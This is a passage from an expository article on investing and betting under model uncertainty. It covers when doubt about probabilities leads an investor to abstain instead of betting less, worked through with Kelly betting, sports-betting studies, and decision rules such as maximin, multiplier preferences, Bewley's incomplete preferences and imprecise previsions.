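An even chance stops the bet because it makes the bet fair at a price of 2. A model that makes bets fair at their market prices is called a pricing measure. It is derived from prices and payoffs alone, so it need not be anyone's forecast. In a market with finitely many states, a pricing measure that gives every state a positive probability exists exactly when there is no arbitrage, meaning no portfolio that cannot lose and might gain. There is only one such measure if the traded assets can reproduce every possible payoff, and many otherwise.

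Suppose the security can also pay 2, and the reference model gives the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The expected payoff is again 2.1. At a price of 2, every model that gives the payoffs 3 and 1 equal probability is a pricing measure. One of them gives each payoff a probability of 1/3, and its divergence from the reference model is 0.019. The one nearest the reference model gives the payoffs probabilities of about 0.298, 0.403 and 0.298, and its divergence is 0.0084.

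In a theorem from November 2026, Aboussalah proves that an investor stops betting exactly when the set of plausible models is large enough to include a pricing measure. The market has one period, finitely many states and no arbitrage. The reference model gives every state a positive probability, and at least one asset has a nonzero expected gain under it. The investor considers every model whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most c. Let c̄ be the smallest divergence of any pricing measure from the reference model. If c is at least c̄, the only optimal choice is to hold no risky asset. If c is below c̄, the investor holds some. The threshold is the same for every utility function that is strictly increasing, strictly concave and smooth at current wealth, so like the limits of the no-trade range, it does not depend on risk aversion. In the example with three payoffs, all such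 investors stop betting when c reaches 0.0084.

When the expected gain is small compared with the standard deviation of the outcomes, the threshold is about half the squared ratio of the expected gain to the standard deviation. In the two-state example, the expected gain at a price of 2 is 0.1 and the standard deviation is close to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.005. A price of 1.9 doubles the expected gain and quadruples the threshold to 0.020.

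### Doubt as risk aversion

Below the threshold, Aboussalah's investor with log utility behaves exactly like a more risk-averse investor who trusts the reference model. The comparison uses *constant relative risk aversion*, a family of utility functions with a parameter γ. Log utility has γ = 1, and investors with a higher γ put a smaller share of their wealth at risk. To see the connection, take a portfolio with final wealth W and write E₀ for an expectation under the reference model. The portfolio's worst-case expected log wealth equals

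max over λ > 0 of { −λ ln E₀[W^(−1/λ)] − λc }.

The first term is the logarithm of the sure amount that an investor with γ = 1 + 1/λ would find as good as W. The second term depends on the amount of doubt but not on the portfolio. For the right value of λ, the doubtful log investor therefore chooses the same portfolio as a trusting investor with that γ. As doubt rises from zero to the threshold, the matching γ rises from 1 without limit. In the even-money example, doubt of d = 0.02 reduces the stake to 6%, the same stake a trusting gambler with γ of about 1.67 would choose.

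This equivalence holds only within one market. At a price of 1.9, the same range of probabilities, 0.53 to 0.57, has the effect of a γ of about 1.25. A fixed amount of doubt can also lead to complete abstention, which no fixed γ can do.

An investor has a range of no-trade prices for a claim that does not yet trade only when doubt exceeds the threshold. Aboussalah uses a century of monthly US stock returns as the reference model to price a one-month put option, which pays off if the market falls by more than 5% relative to Treasury bills. An investor whose doubt is 0.186 times the threshold has a single no-trade price for the option, at 0.613% of the forward price of the market. At 1.5 times the threshold, the no-trade range runs from 0.450% to 0.754%. Below the threshold, the investor already holds stock, so one model is the worst for the whole portfolio, and a small position in the option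 barely changes it. Above the threshold, the investor holds nothing, so buying and selling the option have different worst cases.

### How many years of data an investor needs

The threshold has a simple form in the Black–Scholes model, in which a stock's volatility and average return are constant. Investors can estimate volatility fairly accurately, but average returns are much harder to estimate, so Aboussalah lets the investor doubt only the average return. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the volatility. Its estimate from n years of data has a standard error of 1/√n, so the t-statistic τ is the estimate times √n.

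Suppose the investor considers every Sharpe ratio within z standard errors of the estimate plausible. If the estimate is positive, the worst case for a buyer is z standard errors below it. The investor buys stock only if this worst case is above zero, which requires τ, the estimate divided by its standard error, to be greater than z. The share of wealth in stock then follows a fractional Kelly rule in which the evidence determines the fraction, 1 − z/τ. The matching risk aversion is γ = τ/(τ − z).

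Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007) had already derived the same rule for a single asset in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*. They build the plausible set from a confidence interval around the estimated returns, and their model allows more uncertainty about some assets than others. They report that, in their data, the resulting portfolios were more stable over time and had higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than those from classical and Bayesian methods.

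Aboussalah applied the rule to US stock returns using a 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96). A share above 1 means the investor borrows to buy stock.

| Data | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Kelly share | Share under doubt | Matching γ | No stock with this many years or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2026 | 0.454 | 4.54 | 2.47 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 18.66 |
| 1990–2026 | 0.588 | 3.56 | 3.87 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 11.1 |

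With a century of data, the doubtful investor still borrows 41% of their wealth to buy more stock. With the same Sharpe ratio but only 18.66 years of data, the investor would hold no stock. The investor needs more than (z/Sharpe ratio)² years of data to hold any stock, so the threshold rises quickly as the Sharpe ratio falls. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, it is 96 years.

These figures are approximate. The rule treats returns in different months as independent, and allowing for their correlation raises γ from 1.76 to 1.86. The t-statistic is also an estimate, and across its 95% interval γ ranges from 1.43 to 4.15.

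### Choosing the size of the plausible set

The theorem holds for any radius, so the investor has to choose one. A common choice is a 95% confidence set built from past data, but "95%" can mean different things.

An investor can choose a set of distributions that contains the true one with 95% confidence. If the reference model is the observed frequencies of M possible outcomes in N independent observations, the set's radius is the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. The investor can instead require 95% confidence about a single number, such as the best growth rate they could achieve. The radius is then 3.84/(2N), however many outcomes there are. With one risky asset, an investor who uses this smaller radius trades exactly when a standard test rejects an average excess return of zero at the 5% level.

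Aboussalah's century of data has 1,203 months. If each month counts as a separate outcome, the smaller radius is 0.186 times the threshold and the larger one is 62 times it. With the same data, an investor using the smaller radius puts 1.32 times their wealth in stock and one using the larger radius holds none, though both could call their set a 95% set. The larger set doesn't actually have 95% coverage, because the approximation behind it needs many observations per outcome. Grouping the months into fewer outcomes helps, but 13 groups are still enough to make an investor using the larger radius abstain if grouping leaves the threshold roughly unchanged. Dependence between months also reduces the coverage. In Aboussalah's simulations with 41 groups, coverage is 85% or 75% instead of 95%, depending on how long the dependence lasts.

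The larger set is appropriate if one set has to support many decisions and prices. For the single question of whether to hold stock, it guards against many errors that don't affect the answer. The smaller set seems better there, but it protects only that decision.

Even with a well-chosen 95% set, declining a bet is weak evidence that the bet is bad. Suppose a gambler has watched N even-money bets and H came up in 55% of them. The smaller radius falls below the threshold of 0.005 after about 380 bets, so the gambler needs roughly that much data before betting. This procedure protects the gambler if the true chance is 0.5, because it leads to a bet in only about 5% of samples. But if the true chance is 0.55, about half the time the observed share after 380 bets will be too low for the gambler to bet, and the gambler will pass up growth of 0.5% per bet.

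The rule also gives values at the edge of the interval the same weight as those at its centre. An investor with a t-statistic of 1.9 holds no stock, although someone with a flat prior over the Sharpe ratio would be 97% sure that it is positive. The 95% level is only a convention. An investor who considers just one standard error on each side would need more than 4.86 years of data before buying any stock, instead of 18.66. With the full century of returns, they would hold 1.93 times their wealth in stock.

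### Tests on sports betting

Sports betting is a useful test because gamblers must estimate the probabilities and quickly learn whether they were right. Two studies compared robust and fractional Kelly betting on real results, and their findings conflict on which earns more.

In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) simulated bets on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse between 2002 and 2016. The robust version of Kelly betting gives less weight to a horse's estimated chance of winning when that estimate is less certain. Gamblers started with 500, and Metel averaged the results over five sets of 1,200 races.

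| Strategy | Final wealth | Races with a bet | Average bet per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 1,039 | 493 | 12.60 |
| Half-Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.39 |
| Robust, 90% confidence | 1,087 | 294 | 18.46 |
| Robust, 99% confidence | 1,244 | 250 | 21.08 |

The most cautious robust gambler earned the most and declined about half of the races on which the full Kelly gambler bet. The remaining bets were larger, although total betting fell by 15%. The half-Kelly gambler halved every bet and earned the least. This is the best evidence here that declining doubtful bets can be better than shrinking all of them. It is quite limited, because Metel fitted the model and simulated the bets on the same races, and five sets of races are too few to rule out luck.

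Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, using 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 US basketball games and 32,000 football matches. They tuned each strategy on one part of the data and tested it on another, with 1,000 reshuffled sequences of bets. Their robust strategy uses a box set like Sun and Boyd's, and their drawdown strategy uses the constraint from Busseti and colleagues. The table gives the median final wealth, then the lowest wealth reached in any sequence, both as multiples of starting wealth.

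| Strategy | Horse racing | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 4.11; 0.00007 | almost 0; almost 0 | almost 0; almost 0 |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39; 0.003 | 2.40; 0.11 | 10.05; 0.03 |
| Kelly with drawdown limit | 3.30; 0.009 | 2.21; 0.14 | 10.25; 0.09 |
| Robust Kelly | 2.97; 0.08 | 1.39; 0.23 | 6.20; 0.28 |

Full Kelly did well only in horse racing, where the gambler's model was more accurate than the odds. In basketball and football the model was less accurate than the bookmaker, and every full Kelly sequence fell below 0.01% of starting wealth at some point. All three modified strategies avoided this. Robust Kelly was the safest of the three in every sport, but it had the lowest median wealth. Uhrín and colleagues recommend fractional Kelly for most gamblers and the robust version for extremely risk-averse ones.

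Differences in tuning probably explain part of the gap between Uhrín and colleagues' result and Metel's. Uhrín and colleagues chose the fraction that had given the highest median wealth on earlier data, subject to a limit on losses, while Metel's fractional gambler always staked half. Uhrín and colleagues chose the size of the box in the same way, so it reflects what had been profitable, not how uncertain the probabilities were. Metel instead derived the amount of caution from the model's estimated errors. Uhrín and colleagues also do not report how many bets each strategy declined, so readers cannot separate the effect of abstaining from the effect of betting less.

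## Which decision rules lead to no bet and which to a smaller one

Among the decision rules for someone who dislikes ambiguity, maximin leads to abstention over a range of prices, but most of the others don't. Suppose again that the security costs 2 and the chance of H lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and that utility is linear in money, which keeps risk aversion out of the comparison. Buying a unit then has an expected gain between −0.2 and +0.4, so a maximin investor declines.

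The maximin rule guarantees that the investor has no expected loss under any plausible model, but it ignores the expected gains under every model except the worst. At a price of 1.81, the expected gain ranges from −0.01 to +0.59 across the models, and a maximin investor still declines. An investor who finds this too cautious has several alternatives.

### Giving some weight to the best case

*Alpha-maxmin*, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, values a position at

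α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility),

where α is between 0 and 1. Maximin is the case α = 1. At a price of 2, a unit bought is worth −0.2α + 0.4(1 − α), or 0.4 − 0.6α, which is positive as long as α is below 2/3. A unit shorted is worth 0.2 − 0.6α, which is positive only if α is below 1/3. The investor therefore abstains only when α exceeds 2/3, and at exactly 2/3 is indifferent between buying and abstaining.

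The investor does not trade at prices from 2.4 − 0.6α to 1.8 + 0.6α. With α = 0.75, this range is 1.95 to 2.25, half as wide as under maximin, and with α = 0.5 it shrinks to the single price of 2.1. An investor with α = 0.6 dislikes ambiguity but still buys at 2.

Anthropelos and Schneider (2022), in *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, derive such a range for plausible sets built around a reference model. One such set contains the chances from 0.4 to 0.7, with 0.55 as the reference. They show that a position is worth its expected utility under the reference model minus a multiple of the standard deviation of utility. That multiple is 2α − 1 times a measure of the set's size, so changing α can have the same effect as changing the set. In the example, an investor with α = 0.75 makes the same trades as a maximin investor who considers chances from 0.475 to 0.625, so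 we can't tell the two apart by their trades.

When α is below 0.5, the investor seeks ambiguity and always takes a position. With α = 0.25 and a price of 2, buying a unit is worth 0.25 and shorting one is worth 0.05, so both are better than holding nothing. As the price rises, the investor switches directly from buying to shorting.

Alpha-maxmin is useful for describing how people behave. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that people seek ambiguity when they feel competent and when an event is unlikely. The rule is harder to defend as advice, because evidence about the security can narrow the plausible set but can't determine how much weight the best case deserves. The rule also gives no weight to models between the two extremes, and Fan and colleagues note that it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that investors may later abandon their own plans.

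### Minimizing regret

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each position with the best one available under the same model. Suppose the investor can hold any amount from −1 to 1 units. If they knew the chance of H, they would buy one unit when it was above 0.5 and short one unit when it was below. Now suppose they hold t units without knowing the chance.

- If the chance of H is 0.7, the best position earns 0.4 and theirs earns 0.4t, a shortfall of 0.4(1 − t).
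- If the chance of H is 0.4, the best position earns 0.2 and theirs earns −0.2t, a shortfall of 0.2(1 + t).

Chances in between lead to smaller shortfalls. Buying more reduces the shortfall at 0.7 and increases it at 0.4, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal:

0.4(1 − t) = 0.2(1 + t), which gives t = 1/3.

The shortfall is then at most 0.27. Holding nothing risks a shortfall of 0.4, and so does buying a whole unit.

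At any price q between 1.8 and 2.4, the same calculation gives a holding of (2.1 − q)/0.3. This is zero only at 2.1, so the investor trades at every other price in that range. If the investor can't divide the stake and must choose −1, 0 or 1 unit, staying out has the smallest maximum regret at every price from 2.0 to 2.2.

The rule is attractive because, unlike maximin, it takes missed gains into account. The main objection is that the answer depends on options the investor doesn't use. If short selling is banned, the best position at a chance of 0.4 is to hold nothing, so the shortfall there is only 0.2t. The holding that minimizes the maximum regret then rises from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the investor was never going to short the security. The size of the position limits also matters. If the investor can hold anything from −10 to 10 units, they buy 3.3, and with no limit every position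 has infinite regret.

### Penalizing distant models

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted methods from control theory for people who have a reference model but don't fully trust it. Their *multiplier preferences* have no fixed plausible set. The investor considers every model, with a penalty for its distance from the reference model P₀, and values a position at

min over P of { E_P[u] + k · KL(P ‖ P₀) }.

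A small k means strong doubt, because distant models then carry little penalty. Take a reference chance of 0.55 and a price of 2, so that t units gain t in state H and lose t in state L. The minimum works out as

−k ln(0.55 · e^(−t/k) + 0.45 · e^(t/k)),

which is largest when the two terms in the brackets are equal. This gives

t = (k/2) · ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.1k.

The investor buys 0.1 units if k is 1, 0.01 if k is 0.1, and 0.001 if k is 0.01. The position shrinks as doubt grows but never reaches zero.

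This is because the worst-case model depends on the size of the holding. With k = 1, the worst-case chance of H is about 0.40 for a holding of 0.3 units, 0.50 for 0.1 units and 0.545 for 0.01 units. As the holding shrinks, the worst case approaches the reference model, under which the bet is favourable. A maximin investor, by contrast, uses 0.4 as the chance of H for even the smallest purchase.

The formula for t also describes an investor who fully trusts the reference model and has exponential utility with absolute risk aversion 1/k. A result by Tomasz Strzalecki, which Aboussalah notes, explains why. In Savage's framework, multiplier preferences are expected-utility preferences with a more concave utility function. According to *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), certainty-independence helps to characterize maximin, while the sure-thing principle helps to characterize multiplier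 preferences. The common choices in Ellsberg's urn violate the sure-thing principle, so an investor who applies one multiplier penalty to red, black and yellow can't make those choices.

Multiplier preferences are convenient for long-run problems because the investor can work backwards from the future one period at a time. But the penalty weight k is measured in units of utility, so its effect depends on the size of the stakes. Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, explains that Pascal Maenhout avoided this problem by making the penalty grow with the investor's overall expected utility. Pathak objects that this change breaks the link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which was the original reason for using these preferences.

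### Averaging over models

The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, replaces the plausible set with a probability distribution μ over models. The investor works out the expected utility under each model, applies an increasing concave function φ to it, and averages the results:

E_μ[φ(E_P[u])].

The curvature of φ represents aversion to ambiguity, just as the curvature of u represents aversion to risk. For a small position, the curvature makes no difference. If wealth w is certain, the slope at zero is

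φ′(u(w)) · u′(w) · (E_μ[E_P[S]] − q).

The term in brackets is an ordinary expected gain, with the models averaged according to μ, so the investor buys when the price is below the average expected payoff and shorts when it is above.

Suppose the investor gives equal weight to the forecasters who put the chance of H at 0.4 and 0.7, and φ(x) = −e^(−ax). At a price of 2, the best holding is ln 2/(0.6a), or about 1.16/a. This is 0.12 units when a = 10 and 0.012 when a = 100. Very strong aversion brings the investor close to maximin, and in practice a holding of 0.012 units may be hard to distinguish from no holding.

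The table shows the units held at several prices under each rule. Utility is linear, holdings must be between −1 and 1, and negative numbers are short positions. The multiplier investor has k = 1 and a reference chance of 0.55.

| Rule | Price 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
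| Multiplier, k = 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Smooth, a = 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.27 |

At a price of 1.7, the bet is favourable at every chance from 0.4 to 0.7. Only the multiplier investor holds back, because they still consider chances below 0.4 possible, though with a larger penalty.

In *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) value the smooth model because it separates what investors believe from how much they dislike ambiguity, and because it is easier to fit to data. But an investor needs to know more to use it than to use a plausible set. Someone who can't say whether the chance of H is 0.4 or 0.7 may be no better at saying how likely each forecaster is to be right. If they can say, one may ask why they don't average the forecasts to 0.55 and act on that. The curvature of φ can also make plans inconsistent over time.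 Borgonovo and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the problem as a worst case over different versions of μ.

### Where the no-trade range comes from

Maximin and multiplier preferences both belong to the family of *variational preferences*, which Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes them as worst-case expected utility with a penalty for each model:

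min over P of { E_P[u] + c(P) },

where the lowest penalty is zero. Under maximin, c is zero inside the plausible set and infinite outside it. Under multiplier preferences, c is k times the KL divergence.

In this family, the models with no penalty determine which prices lead to no trade. If the investor's wealth is certain and they hold none of the asset, every model gives the same expected utility, so the worst-case models are those with no penalty. For a very small trade, only these models matter, and they act like a maximin investor's plausible set. The investor therefore doesn't trade at prices between the lowest and highest expected payoffs under these models.

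For the maximin investor, every chance from 0.4 to 0.7 is penalty-free, so the investor stays out at prices from 1.8 to 2.4. For the multiplier investor, only the reference model is penalty-free, so the investor stays out only at a price of 2.1. An investor can also fall between these two, staying out between 2.0 and 2.2 if the penalty is zero for chances from 0.5 to 0.6 and rises gradually outside that range. The smooth investor in the table also belongs to this family, with the average chance of 0.55 as the only penalty-free model, although smooth preferences with other choices of φ generally don't.

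A decision rule leads to no bet over a range of prices, even when the bet is divisible, if it uses a fixed set of plausible probabilities and puts extra weight on the worst case in that set. Maximin puts all the weight on the worst case, and alpha-maxmin puts enough there when α is above 0.5. Aversion to ambiguity alone doesn't produce such a range.

The rules also differ when people can hedge instead of declining. *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) considers a person who divides lottery tickets between an event and its complement at given odds. One division yields the same number of tickets whether or not the event happens. A maximin bettor who puts the event's probability between 0.4 and 0.7 chooses this perfect hedge whenever the odds correspond to a probability inside that range. Multiplier and smooth bettors also divide their tickets over a range of odds,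 but they shift the division gradually as the odds change and hedge perfectly at only one value of the odds. Spreading bets is therefore evidence of ambiguity aversion, but it doesn't show whether the aversion is of the kind that leads to abstention.

### A set and a penalty that agree at only one price

A fixed set and a penalty can lead to the same choice in a particular problem. The penalty k then acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the gain in guaranteed utility from tightening the limit on KL divergence by a small unit. Pathak reports an argument by Hansen, Sargent and two coauthors that this match is only local, since for a given limit no single k makes the two methods rank all options the same way.

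The difference appears when the price changes. Suppose three investors each have log utility, wealth of 100 and a reference chance of 0.55. The first trusts the reference model. The second applies the maximin rule to chances from 0.53 to 0.57. The third uses a penalty with k = 1.49 and, at a price of 2, buys the same amount as the second.

| Price | Units held, no doubt | Units held, fixed set | Units held, penalty |
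|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| 2.00 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.05 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.08 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty cuts every purchase by about 40%, while the fixed set cuts each one by about four units, which is the same contrast as between fractional Kelly and worst-case betting. A single observed purchase at 2 isn't enough to tell which rule someone follows, but a second purchase at 1.90 or 2.08 is.

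If the doubt comes from estimation error, the fixed set seems more natural. An estimate of the chance of H is just as uncertain at a price of 2.08 as at 1.90, and at 2.08 the likely error is larger than the apparent advantage. The penalty, however, avoids a sharp boundary. The fixed-set investor treats a chance of 0.53 as fully relevant and 0.529 as irrelevant, and few people have evidence that supports that distinction.

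Pathak objects to both versions when they use distance from a reference model. The investor must know the reference model to measure that distance, and Pathak asks why someone who knows it would act as if a worse one were true. One answer is that a reference model can be the best available estimate without being known to be right. The objection also does not apply to a set such as 0.4 to 0.7 if the set comes from two forecasts and has no single model at its centre.

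### When doubt increases a holding

Most portfolio studies find that doubt makes investors more cautious. Maenhout found this for one risky asset, and Raman Uppal and Tan Wang found it for several. *Dynamic portfolio optimization with ambiguity aversion* reports that Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu's robust investors trade less aggressively on signals that predict returns. Borgonovo and colleagues study fund managers whose option-like pay rewards risk-taking. In their model, ambiguity-averse managers give more weight to bad outcomes and hold less in risky assets, especially where the contract would otherwise encourage large risks.

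With more than one risky asset, however, doubt can increase the holding of one of them. *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* (Vardas and Xepapadeas, 2004) studies an investor with multiplier preferences who can hold a riskless asset and two correlated risky ones. If the correlation is below about 0.71, doubt reduces both risky holdings. If it is higher, doubt can raise one holding while lowering the other, and the total share of wealth in risky assets can rise.

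Suppose asset A has a volatility of 10% and asset B has a volatility of 30%. Their correlation is 0.9, both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and the investor's relative risk aversion is 4. If the investor has no doubt about the model, they put 53% of their wealth in A and 18% in B. With moderate doubt (a coefficient of 0.2 on the model-error term in Vardas and Xepapadeas's formula), they put 71% in A and 4% in B, which raises the total invested in the two assets from 70% to 75%.

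Doubt about the model leads the investor to put more money into the two assets in total, but the volatility of the whole portfolio falls from 10.3% to 8.3%. In the model, a single error affects the average returns of both assets, and B is more exposed to it relative to its volatility. The investor therefore replaces some of B with a larger amount of A, which is less volatile. The investor has become more cautious if we measure caution by risk taken, but not if we measure it by money invested.

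The result also depends on what the investor doubts. Vardas and Xepapadeas assume a common error to keep the model simple. If the investor has separate and equal doubts about the two independent shocks that drive the returns, their general formula shrinks every holding by the same proportion. *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings with Stochastic Investment Opportunity Set* (Vardas and Xepapadeas, 2005) lets average returns or volatility vary randomly over time. In that model, doubt always lowers the holding of a single risky asset under certain conditions on correlations, but with two risky assets it can again raise the total.

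A more intuitive reason for a holding to rise is that the investor doubts some returns more than others. Suppose the investor in the same example doubts only the part of B's return that is unrelated to A, and does so enough to halve the holding of B. The holding of A then rises from 53% to 76%, because A can replace much of the exposure that B provided. Vardas and Xepapadeas suggest that this helps explain *home bias*, investors' habit of holding mostly domestic shares, if people trust their models of domestic companies more than their models of foreign ones.

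## Declining because the options cannot be ranked

Every rule so far ranks any two options or ties them. A maximin investor who stays out at a price of 2 prefers staying out to buying. Another kind of investor cannot rank the two options, and stays out at the same price because of a further assumption about what they do in that case. The two investors behave alike if they start with cash, but not if they already own the security.

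### Preference only when every model agrees

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, removes *completeness* from the standard theory. This is the assumption that a person can rank any two options. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, apply the theory to markets and state the rule that takes its place. A person prefers f to g exactly when

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C,

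where C is the plausible set. If C contains only one probability, this is ordinary expected utility.

In the running example, utility is linear in money. At a price of 2, buying the security has a positive expected gain under some plausible models and a negative one under others, so the investor prefers neither buying nor staying out to the other. At a price of 1.7, the expected gain is positive under every plausible model, so the investor prefers to buy.

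Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If a broker offered a rebate of 0.01 to anyone who bought at 2, an indifferent investor would buy. Bewley's investor would still have no preference, because the rebate only raises the lowest expected gain from −0.20 to −0.19. This investor would prefer buying only if the rebate exceeded 0.2.

Maximin keeps the completeness axiom of expected utility theory but limits independence to mixtures with constant acts. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) points out that Bewley's theory keeps independence for all mixtures and gives up only completeness. Bewley's theory therefore allows the common choices in Ellsberg's urn but doesn't predict them. The person can't rank the two bets in either pair, so the opposite choices are also allowed.

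### Why inertia is a separate assumption

The preference rule doesn't require the investor to stay out at a price of 2. They can't rank buying, shorting and holding nothing, so they could choose among the three by coin toss without violating any preference. Bewley adds *inertia*, the assumption that there is a status quo and that a person leaves it only for an option they prefer. An investor whose status quo is cash then stays out at every price from 1.8 to 2.4, the same range as under maximin.

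The central problem in the published version of the paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is how to make inertia precise and defend it as rational. The defence relies on a modest idea of rationality, in which a rational person's behaviour serves whatever preferences they have, but not every choice reveals a preference. An investor who keeps their cash at 2 does not necessarily think cash is better.

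Inertia does not settle every choice. Suppose the investor can either buy at 1.7, with an expected gain between 0.1 and 0.7, or accept a gift of 0.3. Both options are better than the status quo under every model, but neither is better than the other under every model. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) adds a second step to choose among the options that beat the status quo. In one version, the person uses a single probability from inside the plausible set. In another, they apply maximin to a smaller set of probabilities.

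Bewley (1989), in *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, uses the theory to explain who innovates. If most people are reluctant to take on new risks they can't evaluate, innovation falls to individual investors who are unusually willing to do so. Having to cooperate makes the reluctance worse. For example, if one partner would buy the security below 1.9 and the other only below 1.8, they buy it together only below 1.8, and a third partner can lower that limit but not raise it. New insurance markets are also hard to start because many people have to overcome their reluctance before the market works.

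### A buying price and a selling price

Statisticians found a similar gap by studying betting prices. Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, which makes the highest buying price equal to the lowest selling price. An investor willing to buy the security only at prices below 2.1 would have to short it at any price above 2.1.

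Cedric Smith questioned this assumption in 1961. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, explain that Smith gave each event a lower and an upper betting price, and allowed a person to abstain at prices in between. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, summarizes the theory he had developed from such ideas, which extends them to any bounded payoff. The *lower prevision* of a payoff is the highest price a person will pay for it, and the *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which they will sell it. In the running example, these are the lower and upper expectations, 1.8 and 2.4. At prices between them, the person is not committed to buying or selling. The theory permits abstention there but doesn't require it, and it has no status quo to determine whether the person abstains.

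De Finetti knew that people's opinions are vague, but Vicig and Seidenfeld report that he replied that physicists also treat a quantity as exact when their instruments are not. In a 1962 paper, he and Savage compared a range of probabilities to the area of a triangle when we know only its longest and shortest sides. We can put limits on the area, but the triangle still has a definite one. De Finetti also complained that imprecision spreads. If the chance that a doctor visits is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the chance that a visit cures the patient is between 0.25 and 0.40, the chance of both is between 0.20 and 0.38.

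The triangle comparison assumes that the person has an exact opinion to discover. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, distinguishes having a definite opinion but being unable to work it out precisely from having no definite opinion because information is missing or contradictory. The comparison fits only the first case. An investor with two conflicting forecasts and no reason to discard either could think for a week and still have no single number. The doctor's range of 0.20 to 0.38 is wide, but the inputs don't support anything narrower. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia (2017), in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning*, argue that de Finetti and Savage, despite their reputation for strictness, both accepted that a range of initial probabilities can sometimes be appropriate for a rational person.

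### Refusing both sides without a sure loss

A more serious argument for a single price uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012) shows that the argument works against people with a range of probabilities only if they must take one side of every bet.

In Bradley's version of Ellsberg's urn, 30 of 100 marbles are red and the rest are yellow or blue. A very cautious person might pay nothing for a ticket that wins 1 if the marble is yellow, since there may be no yellow marbles, and nothing for a similar ticket on blue. If they must take a side, refusing to pay 0.1 for the ticket on yellow commits them to paying 0.9 for a ticket on "not yellow", and likewise for "not blue". They will also pay 0.6 for a ticket on "not red", which has a 0.7 chance of winning.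 The three tickets cost 2.4, and exactly two win whichever colour is drawn, so the person is certain to lose 0.4.

Someone who can refuse both sides avoids this. The chance that the marble is not yellow lies between 0.3 and 1, so they pay at most 0.3 for that ticket and at most 1.3 for all three. According to Bradley, people can be unwilling to bet on yellow because they have evidence against it or because they have little evidence at all, and only the first is a reason to take the other side.

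A person can't suffer a sure loss if they buy any payoff only at or below its lower expectation and sell it only at or above its upper expectation, using the same plausible set throughout. Under any model in the set, every trade then has an expected gain of at least zero, and so does the total. The total therefore can't lose money in every state, because its expected gain would then be negative under every model.

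The prices must still come from one set. In an example from Miranda, a contestant draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black, and a second pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. A contestant who pays €5,000 for the first and €5,500 for the second has spent €10,500 on prizes that together never pay more than €10,000. Separate buying and selling prices would not prevent this loss.

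De Finetti and Savage worried instead that someone who refuses both sides will miss a sure gain. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example. One hundred tickets, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, each pay €100 if an event happens. Another 100, at the same prices, each pay €100 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the chance of the event at 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on it and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone who puts the chance between 0.53 and 0.73, and judges each ticket separately, buys only the 53 cheapest on it and the 27 cheapest against it.

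| Buyer | Total cost | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0.63 | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| Range from 0.53 to 0.73 | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |

The second buyer is €90 worse off either way. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that this buyer would judge each ticket separately. The 20 tickets that only the first buyer takes cost €910 together and pay €1,000 whatever happens. Under every plausible model, buying all 20 is better than buying none of them, so the second buyer would take them as a bundle. As with the two colour tickets in Ellsberg's urn, the buyer has to look at the whole set of offers.

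### Which options remain permissible

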